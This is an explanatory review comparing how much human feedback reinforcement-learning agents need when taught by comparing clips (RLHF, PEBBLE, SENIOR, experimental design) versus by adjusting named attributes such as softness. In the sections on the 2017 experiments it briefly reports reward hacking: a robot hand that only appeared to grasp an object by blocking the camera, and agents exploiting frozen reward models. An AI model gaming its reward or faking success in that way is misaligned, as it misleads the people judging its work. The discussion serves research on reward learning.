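# Teaching agents by comparing behaviour or by adjusting named attributes: how much human feedback each needs

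## Two ways to tell a learning agent what you want

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number called a reward after each action and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. Somebody has to decide what to reward, and many of the things people want from a robot are hard to express as a number. One popular solution, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is to repeatedly show a person two short recordings of the agent and ask which is better. Alternatively, the person can ask for "faster" or "softer" movements, once the system has learned what those words mean for its own movements. The two approaches need very different amounts of human effort, partly from different people.

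*Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) gives the example of a two-legged robot that does chores around a house. When the household is asleep at night, its owner wants it to walk naturally, but more softly and with smaller steps.

### The trouble with formulas

An engineer would first try writing a formula for the reward. Guan and colleagues give the example of the simulated humanoid in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of practice tasks. The humanoid's built-in reward combines explicit quantities such as moving speed and control force. An agent that maximises this reward runs at the specified speed, but its movement looks unnatural. *NaviGait* (2025), a paper on two-legged walking, says that simple rewards such as "go forward" may also produce gaits that are unsafe or unpleasant to look at, and that designing a better reward can be "taxing and unintuitive".

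The usual fix is to add terms to the reward. The humanoid reward in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has seventeen, each with its own weight. One rewards the robot for moving its legs symmetrically, another rewards it for holding its body at a set height, and the "soft landing" term subtracts a thousandth of a point per unit of force as a foot touches down. No term measures how natural the motion is, because nobody has a good measure of that. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) observe in *AMP* that examples of natural motion are common, but identifying what makes them natural is hard. Animators have tried stand-ins such as symmetry, stability and low effort, but somebody has to balance these against one another, and may have to do it again for each task.

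A short formula is sometimes enough. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained humanoids to walk with fewer than ten reward terms, where earlier work often used more than twenty, and they describe the resulting behaviour as natural. However, they write that their goal "is not to enforce a particular style", whereas the owner of the night-time robot wants one.

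Specialists can sometimes express even "softer" as a formula. Watanabe, Miki and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot*, did this for aibo, Sony's robot dog, whose owners complain about loud footsteps. They reasoned that the noise depends mostly on how fast a foot is moving when it meets the floor, so they included a penalty on that speed in a reward of fourteen terms. Their early attempts either failed to converge or produced a dog that stood still. They succeeded by training in two stages, first teaching the dog to walk under a mild penalty and then making the penalty on foot speed five times as heavy. In simulation the feet came down at 0.123 metres per second, compared with 0.417 under a standard reward. The real dog walked more quietly than under Sony's own quiet-walking controller, but this version was the worst of those tested at climbing slopes.

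A formula for quiet walking exists for one robot, and it took a good deal of expert work. The owner of a household robot cannot do that work, but can watch the robot cross the hall and say "softer" or "smaller steps". Guan and colleagues start from the observation that people who cannot define a walking style often still know how they would like to change it.

### States, actions and rewards

At each moment $t$ the robot is in a state $s_t$, which might consist of its joint angles, its speed and which feet are on the floor. It takes an action $a_t$, for instance a set of target positions for its joints. Its policy $\pi$ is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. A trajectory is a recorded stretch of behaviour,

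$$\tau = \big((s_0,a_0),(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_l,a_l)\big),$$

and "clip" and "segment" are other words for the same thing. Some systems record only the states. The reward function assigns a number $r_t$ to each step, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total $E\big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\big]$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below one, makes later rewards count for less.

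Hand-written rewards are often weighted sums of features, which are measurable quantities such as forward speed or the force of a footfall. If $\phi(\tau)$ lists the feature totals over a trajectory $\tau$ and $w$ lists their weights, the reward is $R(\tau)=w^\top\phi(\tau)$. A reward model $\hat r$ is a function, commonly a neural network, that the system instead learns from people's answers to represent what they want. The policy trains on the model's scores as if they were the true reward. Preference-based reinforcement learning means learning a reward model from comparisons and training a policy on it. For agents of this kind, it is the same as RLHF.

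### What a system learns from one comparison

Something has to connect the reward model's scores to the person's choices. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952. The reward model adds up its predicted rewards over each of two clips, and the probability that the person picks the first is

$$P[\tau^1 \succ \tau^2] = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s_t^1,a_t^1)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s_t^1,a_t^1)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(s_t^2,a_t^2)},$$

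where $\tau^1 \succ \tau^2$ means that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2.

Suppose each clip has twenty steps, and the model predicts 0.1 per step for a soft walk and 0.05 per step for a louder one. The sums are 2 and 1. Since $e^2\approx 7.39$ and $e^1\approx 2.72$, the probability that the person picks the soft walk is $7.39/(7.39+2.72)\approx 0.73$. This probability depends only on the difference between the sums, so 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. Equal sums give 0.5, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the method up to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in two players' ratings predicts the chance of a win.

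Training then adjusts $\hat r$ to make the answers people actually gave as probable as possible, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\tau^1,\tau^2,y)} \Big( y(1)\log P[\tau^1\succ\tau^2] + y(2)\log P[\tau^2\succ\tau^1] \Big).$$

The label $y$ is $(1,0)$ if the person chose clip 1, $(0,1)$ for clip 2 and $(0.5,0.5)$ for a tie. If the person picks the soft walk in the example, the loss is $-\ln 0.73\approx 0.31$. If they pick the loud one, the loss is about 1.31 and the correction to the model is larger. People make careless mistakes even when one clip is obviously better, but the formula gives such mistakes almost no probability when the difference is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any answer is random, so that no predicted probability can exceed 0.95.

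How much can the system learn from one such answer? A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both outcomes were equally likely beforehand, and a two-way choice can never carry more than that. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write the expected information that an answer $q$ to a question $Q$ gives about the weights $w$ as

$$I(w;q\mid Q) = H(q\mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q\mid w,Q)\big],$$

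where $H$ is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. The system's uncertainty about the answer, $H(q\mid Q)$, is at most $\log_2 2 = 1$ when there are two options, and the person's own uncertainty comes off that. A comparison therefore yields a full bit only if the system has no idea which clip the person will choose and the person has no doubt at all. (An "about equal" button raises the ceiling to $\log_2 3$, roughly 1.58 bits.)

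Most comparisons yield well under one bit. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a robot asking whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Nobody can see the difference, so the answer is close to a coin toss, even though the question splits the range of possible speeds in half. The answer in the walking example is only a little more informative. It carries about 0.16 of a bit if the system assigns equal probability to the soft clip leading by one point and trailing by one, and the person answers as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

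A comparison also doesn't show why the person chose as they did. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) explains that, with perfectly reliable answers, each choice rules out only the weightings under which the rejected clip would have scored higher. If the winning clip was softer, had shorter steps and was also slower, the owner may care about noise or step length, or may simply like a slow robot. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) therefore treat the "why" as a separate question that the robot has to ask. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* that the person has to watch two clips to supply at most one bit of information, while somebody who says "move faster" has watched one clip and named the property.

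Better-chosen comparisons recover some of this. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a method designed around people's limited attention. The robot works out which features a person's earlier demonstrations taught poorly, favours pairs of clips that differ in those features, and tells the person to focus on them. In simulation, choosing questions this way beat ordinary active comparison by up to 30.8% when questions were few. In a user study, choosing the questions this way and telling people what to focus on each improved the learned reward. The method needs a list of candidate features at the outset, so it already relies on named properties.

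The one-bit limit cannot by itself explain why users must make hundreds of comparisons. Suppose softness and step size each come in ten levels. That makes 100 combinations, and seven perfect yes-or-no answers could identify any one of them, since $2^7=128$. Attribute feedback with four possible messages ("softer", "less soft", "larger steps" and "smaller steps") carries only two bits per answer at most. Much of any saving must therefore come from what the system has learned before the user gives any feedback. A new reward model has no representation of softness and must learn one from choices between clips, whereas a system with named attributes has already learned one from labels that somebody supplied.

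### What people can state and what they can only recognise

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, distinguish explicit task knowledge, which a person can state, from tacit task knowledge, which a person has but can't spell out. A rule to keep out of the nursery after nine is explicit, while knowing what a natural walk looks like is tacit. Christiano and colleagues focused on the tacit kind, aiming at tasks where people can only "recognize" the behaviour they want. People can also be wrong about what they want. Basu and colleagues cite their earlier finding that people think they want a self-driving car to drive as they do, but actually want it to drive more defensively.

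Formulas belong at the stateable end of this line, since the whole wish has to be put into symbols. Comparisons belong at the other end, because the user needs no words. In theory comparisons also work for wishes the user could have stated, but Kambhampati and colleagues call that "wildly cumbersome". An owner who wants smaller steps has to judge pair after pair until the system learns this preference. Attribute adjustment sits between the two. The user says which property should go up or down, and the learned model supplies the tacit part. In a short summary of *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, Guan (2023) gives the example of how a robot can walk naturally within the limits set on softness and step size.

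There is no sharp line between tacit and explicit knowledge. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) recounts that Michael Polanyi, the philosopher behind the idea of tacit knowing, denied a clean division, and that later writers placed the two on one continuum. Kambhampati and colleagues note that people coin terms even for mostly tacit skills such as basketball. Where a robot owner's wish falls on the continuum depends partly on the robot, because the owner can't use the word "softer" until somebody has taught it to the system. An owner who dislikes a gait but can't say what is wrong with it gets little help from named attributes, but can still compare examples of behaviour.

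### What an answer costs

The burden of teaching an agent depends partly on how many queries, or requests for feedback, a person has to answer. This number can mislead on its own because some answers take much longer than others. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues judged clips of one or two seconds and took three to five seconds per answer, so they could give hundreds or thousands of answers in a few hours. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), people compared vibrations by feel and took 12 minutes and 43 seconds to make 40 comparisons, or about 19 seconds each.

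The slowest case comes from *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, in which Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with paralysis how fast an assistive robot should move in the kitchen, how far away it should stay and how often it should notify them. Covering every pair of settings would have taken 153 comparisons. Participants completed about 41, at roughly 44 seconds each, before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes. At that pace, the full set would have taken nearly two hours. The same people took 4 minutes and 10 seconds to complete a plain questionnaire, and 6 minutes and 16 seconds to give free comments in speech or text. This is a harsh test of comparisons, since a system that chose its questions well would not ask about every pair. These users could also largely state what they wanted.

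Some researchers build answering time into the method. *Beyond Labels* (2026) estimates how many seconds a person will need to answer each query and selects queries for information per expected second. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's expected information, and the robot stops asking when no remaining question's expected information exceeds its penalty.

Mental effort depends on more than time. Researchers often measure it with the NASA-TLX, a survey in which people rate things like mental demand, effort and frustration. Participants in the kitchen study rated giving free comments as less mentally and physically demanding than filling in the questionnaire, although the comments took two minutes longer. Effort ratings also vary widely between people. In the vibration study, the average was 7.69 out of 20, with a standard deviation of 6.49.

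Adjusting named attributes also depends on labels gathered in advance. Guan and colleagues needed roughly 200 labelled clips before their system could respond to words like "softer". They expect these labels to come from the agent builder, the engineer who prepares the system, and not normally from the end user. They name reducing this work as a goal for future research. Two hundred clips is a lot of labelling for a single user, but it averages one clip each if 200 users share the system. Later users benefit from those labels only if they want the attributes the builder thought of.

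Studies of these methods do not all measure human feedback in the same way. Christiano and colleagues report the number of comparisons and the hours of human time. Guan and colleagues count the end user's answers and report the builder's labels separately. Yang and colleagues also measure how time-efficient their method is for real users. Many of the counts come from simulated users, which are programs that answer queries using a known target or reward. These counts do not measure the time or effort a person would spend watching clips and answering.

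## The 2017 experiments: learning behaviour from hundreds or thousands of comparisons

The idea that teaching an agent by comparisons takes hundreds or thousands of answers comes from experiments that Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI and DeepMind, published in 2017. Guan and colleagues later used this method as the baseline for their own.

Earlier systems had learned from comparisons, but only on small problems. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) scored whole trajectories with a weighted sum of features and needed about 15 rankings for tasks such as driving an underpowered car up a hill. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli) used short clips and policies built on hand-designed features. Both were tested with simulated experts. Christiano and colleagues describe the features in both as hand-coded, though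 the program in *APRIL* found its own by clustering sensor readings. Their own system replaced such features with neural networks that learned the reward, in some tasks directly from screen images.

### How the algorithm works

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm shifts its policy towards behaviour that the current reward model scores highly.
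2. A selection program takes pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie or clicks "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair.
3. A training program refits the reward model to the answers, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

At the start, the agent moves at random and the reward model's scores are meaningless. The person's first answers only separate bad movement from slightly less bad movement, but that is enough to improve the policy, which then produces better clips for the person to judge. The person makes comparisons less often as training continues. In the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons used clips from the untrained policy. After $T$ frames of training, the labelling rate was proportional to $2\times10^6/(T+2\times10^6)$, so it had halved by two million frames.

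The reward model is an average of three networks, known as an ensemble. Each network trains on its own random resample of the answers, so their predictions tend to match where the answers provide enough evidence and to differ where they don't. To choose which pairs to show the person, the selection program draws ten times as many candidates as it needs, has each network predict the person's choice, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. For example, if the three networks put the chance that the person picks the left clip at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the variance is high, so the program is likely to select the pair. If all three predict 0.5, the average is the same but the variance is zero, so the program skips the pair.

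Allowing for 10% random answers limits the effect of careless clicks. If the model scores one clip ten points above another and the person accidentally clicks on the lower-scoring one, the loss on that answer is about 3, compared with about 10 under the plain formula.

### How many answers each task took

Most of the tasks were standard benchmarks that already had a reward function. Christiano and colleagues hid this reward from the agent and used it only to measure the results and to run simulated users. They also removed clues that might reveal the goal, for example by blacking out the score in each Atari game.

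| Task | Comparisons by people | Who answered | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of eight simulated robot tasks | 700 | Contractors (one of the researchers for two tasks) | Roughly 30 minutes to an hour |
| Each of seven Atari games | 5,500 | Contractors | About 5 hours |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | The researchers | Under an hour |
| Running on one leg | 800 | The researchers | Under an hour |
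| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | The researchers | About an hour |

With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward, although training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated answers, they did slightly better than those robots. Christiano and colleagues suggest this is because the learned reward also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success, which makes it easier to learn from. In the Atari games Pong and BeamRider, a shooting game, 3,300 simulated answers were enough to match or come close to ordinary reinforcement learning, but agents trained on simulated answers never reached that level in Breakout or Space Invaders.

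The times depend on quick answers. The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so 5,500 comparisons would fit into five hours only if they worked near the faster speed. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, budgeted for 750 answers an hour. At that pace, the 5,500 comparisons for an Atari game would take more than seven hours.

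The backflip shows the method's value best because it had no ready-made reward function. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers spent two hours writing one by hand, and it produced a flip that was "a lot less elegant" than the one trained from under an hour of comparisons. During the comparisons, the agent accumulated about 70 hours of experience in a simulator that ran much faster than real time.

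On the benchmark tasks, the contractors judged clips by written criteria from Christiano and colleagues, not by their own tastes. For the one-legged robot, the better clip was the one in which its centre moved farther to the right, and rough ties went to the clip with the higher centre. Before judging an Atari game, contractors were supposed to play it for five minutes. These counts therefore show how many comparisons it takes to convey a goal that somebody has already put into words. The three new behaviours are closer to a person teaching an agent what they themselves want, but the people who compared those clips had designed the system.

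### Real people and simulated users

The simulated user always picks the clip with the higher true reward, and declares a tie if the rewards are equal. On the robot tasks, people's answers were between half as efficient as simulated answers and equally efficient. On most Atari games, 5,500 answers from people did as well as 5,500 simulated answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 simulated answers (40% fewer).

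People sometimes did better. The contractors who judged a four-legged robot were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and their feedback taught it more effectively than the simulated user's did. In the driving game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes anyone. Contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and their agent outperformed one trained on the game's own score. All of these comparisons are a little shaky because Christiano and colleagues ran each task only once with real people, but averaged three or five runs with simulated users.

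The clearest failure with real people was Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks. The agent eventually performed almost as well as ordinary reinforcement learning when trained on simulated answers, but it never learned to beat the first level when trained on real ones. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to judge. The follow-up study by Ibarz and colleagues lends this some support. Their Qbert reward model, trained on people's answers, missed fine distinctions over short stretches, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but tracked the score well over longer ones. This was an easier test, however, because the agent also had expert demonstrations to start from. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's post about the original experiments, names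 Breakout as another game where the system "failed to work at all".

Ibarz and colleagues found that between 5% and 10% of their contractors' answers were mistakes. The assumption that 10% of answers are random therefore looks reasonable or slightly optimistic, since half of those random answers would be right, leaving only 5% wrong. Mistakes at this rate did little harm in most games, but answers that consistently favoured the wrong goal did more. In Pong and Breakout, contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the agent could sometimes gain by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. People can also misread what they see. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers had to add thick white lines to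 the scene to help people judge depth.

Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, list other things that simulated users leave out, including fatigue, distraction, misunderstanding of the task and delay. One example comes from the 2017 experiments, where progress on the one-legged robot was irregular because one contractor did not keep to the usual labelling schedule.

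### Why the answers have to come during training

Christiano and colleagues tested whether the timing of feedback matters by collecting all the labels at the start of training. This was one of a set of ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes, and it used simulated answers. The results were poor and sometimes bizarre. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

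This is because the agent's behaviour changes during training. Early clips show a clumsy player, so a reward model trained on them has no data on what a better player might do. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that nobody has judged, where the reward model can only extrapolate. Some of its reward estimates will be too high, and reinforcement learning steers the agent towards the behaviour that receives them. If a person is still comparing clips, they will soon see this strange behaviour and can mark it down.

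Even a reward model from a successful run can fail in this way. Ibarz and colleagues froze finished reward models and used them to train new agents from scratch. In no game was this significantly better than learning the reward and the behaviour together. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it was much worse, because the new agents found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the game score fell sharply. Ibarz and colleagues saw such persistent exploitation only when the feedback had stopped.

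The person answering has to be available for as long as training runs, which was about a day for an Atari game. The five hours of human time on a game were therefore spread across the run. Contractors in 2017 signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet, and their instructions told them to wait a minute and refresh the page if the server ran out of clips. In the 2018 study, people labelled a new batch of clips about every six hours.

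### Longer clips and better questions

Christiano and colleagues also tried single frames instead of clips in the robot tasks, but they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. A still image of a robot in mid-stride doesn't show whether it is about to recover or fall. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, and they took longer to watch. With very short clips, people needed a while to work out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, their answering time grew roughly in line with the length of the clip. To save human time, the researchers aimed for the shortest clips past that point, which lasted one to two seconds.

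Choosing questions by disagreement was less successful. Christiano and colleagues call their selection rule "a crude approximation", and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over random selection and dropped the ensemble, which had also slowed down the updates to the reward model. This is a little surprising, because clever questions had worked very well on one of the earlier, smaller problems. On the hill-climbing car, Wilson and colleagues needed more than 500 random queries to match 50 that their system had chosen for their expected effect on its beliefs. (On two of their other three problems, choosing the queries barely helped.)

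*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) offers an explanation. The pairs that most divide the ensemble often show behaviour that the current policy rarely produces. The person's answer may improve the reward model overall, but it does little for the agent's learning at that point because the improvement is in a region the agent isn't visiting. If this is right, some of the hundreds of answers were wasted, and later methods might need fewer.

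### What the counts mean for a developer and for a user

Christiano and colleagues thought the amount of human labelling required was already nearly low enough. They estimated that 5,000 labels take about five hours, which costs about $36 at the US minimum wage. A day of computing for the same Atari game cost about $25. Because these costs were comparable, they argued that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. Even if labels were free, the developer would still pay $25 of the $61 total.

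For a developer with one task to teach, I find no reason to quarrel with the order of magnitude.

At the slower pace of 750 answers an hour, the labour would come to about $48. Engineering costs far more than these few hours of paid work. Matthew Rahtz's *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes rebuilding the 2017 system as a side project, which took about eight months instead of the planned three and roughly $850 of computing. Settings that had worked once on the simplest test task turned out to succeed in only one run out of three.

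Guan and colleagues say the same method has "intolerably high feedback complexity". But an earlier survey that Guan co-wrote, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019), says that learning from comparisons "drastically reduces human effort", since people need to judge as little as 1% of what the agent does. These descriptions can both be true. Judging 1% of an agent's actions is far less work than judging all of them, but when the agent learns from millions of actions, 1% is still a lot to judge.

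The main difference is who answers and how often. The $36 pays for one task, which a developer defines once and hires people to label. Guan and colleagues count the labels that each user must supply for each task. Suppose a thousand households own the walking robot and each wants one change to its gait. If every change took 700 comparisons, as the simulated robot tasks did, the owners would have to answer 700,000 questions between them. At three to five seconds each, this would take about 580 to 970 hours of unpaid work. An owner who later wanted a different gait for the daytime would have to start again.

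The developer cannot easily do this training for owners, because their wishes differ and mostly arise after the robot is in the house. Reusing an old reward model might help, but Guan and colleagues point out that it is hard to interpret what such a network has learned, so it is unclear how to adapt it to another user's goal. Their word "intolerably" is a judgement rather than a measured limit. Some owners might happily spend 45 minutes teaching a robot to walk quietly, though probably not every time they change their minds.

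Leike and colleagues, who were among the 2017 researchers, wrote that the method did not put an "onerous burden" on the person, but that it would have to use fewer clip pairs before it could be applied to real-world problems. They suggested several directions, including letting people give feedback in natural language.

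## PEBBLE and its successors: keeping comparisons but needing fewer from people

The 2017 method wasted human answers in two ways. Its first questions showed robots moving at random, which gave people little to choose between. Its learning algorithm also discarded most of the agent's experience, so training took a long time and needed human feedback throughout. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) addressed both problems while still asking people to compare clips. Later researchers have tried to reduce the feedback further by changing how the system chooses clips and how many a person judges at once, and by testing whether a person has to answer at all.

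### Exploring before the first question

PEBBLE starts with a period of practice in which nobody gives feedback. The agent receives an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states,

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t)=\log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k}\rVert,$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th closest state among all those the agent has visited. A robot lying on the floor in a posture it has held many times has close neighbours in its memory and earns little. If it gets up on its knees for the first time, the new posture is far from anything in memory and earns more. After 10,000 steps of this practice the agent has a varied repertoire, so the first clips give the person something to judge.

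From then on, the system alternates between collecting a batch of comparisons and training the agent on the updated reward model. In the walking tasks, it collected a new batch every 20,000 steps, or about 20 attempts at the task. By default, the system picks the pairs for which the reward model's prediction is closest to 50:50.

The biggest change is in how the agent is trained. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which learn from the agent's latest behaviour and then discard it, because the reward model keeps changing and the rewards attached to old experience go out of date. An off-policy algorithm stores its experience in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly. It needs much less practice, but it would keep learning from outdated rewards.

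PEBBLE solves this by rescoring the whole buffer whenever the reward model changes. Suppose an early reward model gives a forward lunge a score of 0.8, and the person then rejects several clips in which a lunge ends in a fall. The updated model might score the same lunge at 0.1. Relabelling gives every similar lunge in the buffer a low score too, so a few answers correct the scores across the whole buffer, including those for behaviour recorded before anyone gave feedback.

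Lee and colleagues tested these parts separately on a four-legged walking robot, using 1,400 simulated answers. Relabelling improved performance significantly, and the exploration phase improved it further. Exploration also helped the 2017 method on two of three tasks.

### What PEBBLE achieved, and with whose answers

| Task | Comparisons | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Three walking and running tasks | 400, 700 or 1,400 | Simulated user |
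| Closing a drawer, opening a window, opening a door, pressing a button | 2,500 to 10,000 | Simulated user |
| Sweeping an object into a hole, opening a drawer | 25,000 or 50,000 | Simulated user |
| A cart swinging a pole | 50 | The researchers |
| A backflip by a one-legged robot | 50 | The researchers |
| A four-legged robot waving a front leg | 200 | The researchers |
| A two-legged robot walking on both legs | 200 | The researchers |

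With 1,400 answers, PEBBLE did as well on the walking and running tasks as the same algorithm trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer on-policy algorithm and gave it up to 2,100 answers, but it still did worse than that algorithm trained on the true reward. This is good evidence that PEBBLE needs fewer answers on these tasks. However, Christiano and colleagues had also used 1,400 simulated answers on their own robot tasks, so PEBBLE's total was no lower than theirs.

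The robot-arm tasks come from Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 simulated manipulation tasks. PEBBLE matched training on the true reward in all six that Lee and colleagues tried, but some runs used far more comparisons than one person would tolerate making. 50,000 comparisons would take between 42 and 69 hours at three to five seconds each.

The results with real people look much better. The backflip took 50 comparisons, compared with 900 in 2017, and none of the behaviours took more than an hour of human time. As in 2017, the researchers made the comparisons themselves. Lee and colleagues show the new behaviours in pictures and videos but do not score them, so it is hard to tell whether the two backflips were equally good.

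The two-legged robot example is the closest to the case of a household robot whose owner wants a different gait. Trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward, the robot earned the maximum score while walking on only one leg. The researchers used 200 comparisons to teach it to walk on both legs, in a more human-like way. At that rate, a thousand owners who each wanted one change would answer 200,000 questions in total, down from 700,000. They would still have to return for every batch of questions during training.

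### Choosing clips that people can tell apart

When a reward model's prediction is close to 50:50, the model may have something to learn, or the two clips may look the same. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SENIOR* that a system that looks for uncertainty may select clips of a robot arm that hardly moves. People struggle to judge such clips, and their answers teach the system little about the task.

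SENIOR therefore filters the pairs by movement. It draws candidate pairs at random and measures how spread out the robot hand's positions are within each clip. It keeps the 30% of pairs with the most movement, finds the main direction of travel in each clip, and shows the person the pairs whose two clips differ most in direction. For example, one clip might show the arm heading for a door lock while the other shows it drifting sideways.

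The second part of SENIOR changes where the agent explores. The agent earns a bonus based on the ratio

$$g(p)=\frac{\hat f_{\mathcal P}(p)}{\hat f_{\mathcal E}(p)},$$

where $\hat f_{\mathcal P}(p)$ measures how common a hand position $p$ is in the preference data and $\hat f_{\mathcal E}(p)$ measures how common it is in the agent's experience. The bonus is largest at positions that feature often in the preference data but that the agent has rarely visited. It fades as training goes on. In the door-lock task, this drew the agent's exploration towards the lock.

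Ni and colleagues tested SENIOR on six Meta-World tasks with a simulated user, allowing 250 answers on four tasks and 1,000 on the other two. PEBBLE alone succeeded in 53% of attempts on average, and adding SENIOR raised this to 86%. Adding SENIOR to Meta-Reward-Net, a later method designed to work with few answers, raised the average from 54% to 97%. On the door lock task, this combination reached nearly 100% with 250 answers, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more.

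In these experiments, the reward model learned more from the chosen pairs. The experiments can't show whether people also find those pairs easier to judge, because a simulated user has no difficulty with any pair. If people do, the method could reduce human effort by more than the experiments measured, since people would answer faster and make fewer mistakes. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the answers wrong, about the highest error rate among contractors in the 2018 Atari study, success fell on both tasks they tried.

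The researchers also ran the trained policies on a real robot arm, which opened a door in 85% of 20 attempts, compared with 55% for the best competing method. All the feedback had come earlier, from the simulated user.

SENIOR reduces the number of answers people have to give, but its filter suits tasks in which an arm has to reach something. If a robot crossed the hall twice, walking much more softly the second time, both recordings would show the same direction of travel. The filter would therefore tend to skip this pair, even though it is the one an owner who wants quiet footsteps most needs to see.

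### Planning a whole batch of questions

In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) choose comparisons using experimental design, the branch of statistics that studies how to choose measurements that together reveal the most. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

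Under these assumptions, a pair of clips matters only through the difference in their features, $x=\phi(\tau)-\phi(\tau')$. The system collects the differences in a matrix,

$$V=\lambda I+\sum_x x x^\top,$$

where $\lambda I$ is a small starting value. The weights that remain plausible after the answers form an ellipsoid, and the larger the determinant of $V$, the smaller its volume. The system therefore picks pairs that make the determinant as large as possible, which statisticians call a D-optimal design.

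For example, suppose the features are softness and step length, $\lambda$ is 1, and there is time for four questions. If all four pairs differ by one unit of softness and not at all in step length, the determinant is $5\times1=5$. If two pairs differ by one unit in softness only and the other two by one unit in step length only, it is $3\times3=9$. The second set is better because the first provides no information about step length. However, the determinant counts a question just as much when the system can already predict the answer.

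The system also requests human comparisons in batches. It collects pairs of clips until comparing them would add enough information, then selects the most useful pairs until they provide as much information as comparing every pair would. People can answer the whole batch at the same time, and the number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of training rounds.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove a limit on the regret, which measures how much true reward the agent loses during training by not yet behaving optimally. Over $T$ rounds with $d$ features, and leaving out logarithmic terms, the regret grows no faster than

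$$\sqrt{\kappa\, d^3\, T},$$

where $\kappa$ is larger when some choices are nearly certain. The average loss per round therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, and it takes four times as many rounds to halve it. Doubling the number of features makes the limit about 2.8 times as high.

This guarantee covers the quality of the behaviour, not the number of questions saved. According to earlier theory that they cite, any method with regret this low needs a number of questions proportional to $T$ in the worst case. The evidence for a saving comes from one experiment, in which a simulated cart balanced a pole and a simulated user answered the questions. Asking about every pair took 150 comparisons, and the version with experimental design reached the highest performance with significantly fewer. Balancing a pole is an easy task, and the researchers call for tests on harder tasks with real people.

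Batching mainly reduces waiting. A company could send 50 questions to 50 people at once, but it would have to account for differences in their reliability. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) estimate these differences during training in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, though so far only with simulated trainers. A single owner would still have to answer every question, but could do so in a few sittings. An engineer also has to supply the features beforehand, and if none of them captures softness, no choice of questions will reveal that the owner wants it.

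### Sorting clips in groups

A system can get more feedback from each minute of a person's time instead of asking fewer questions. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built an interface for comparing whole groups of clips. One side of the screen shows all the agent's recent behaviours in a circular chart, with similar movements next to each other. The user selects two groups, watches them side by side, moves any clip that doesn't fit, and says which group is better.

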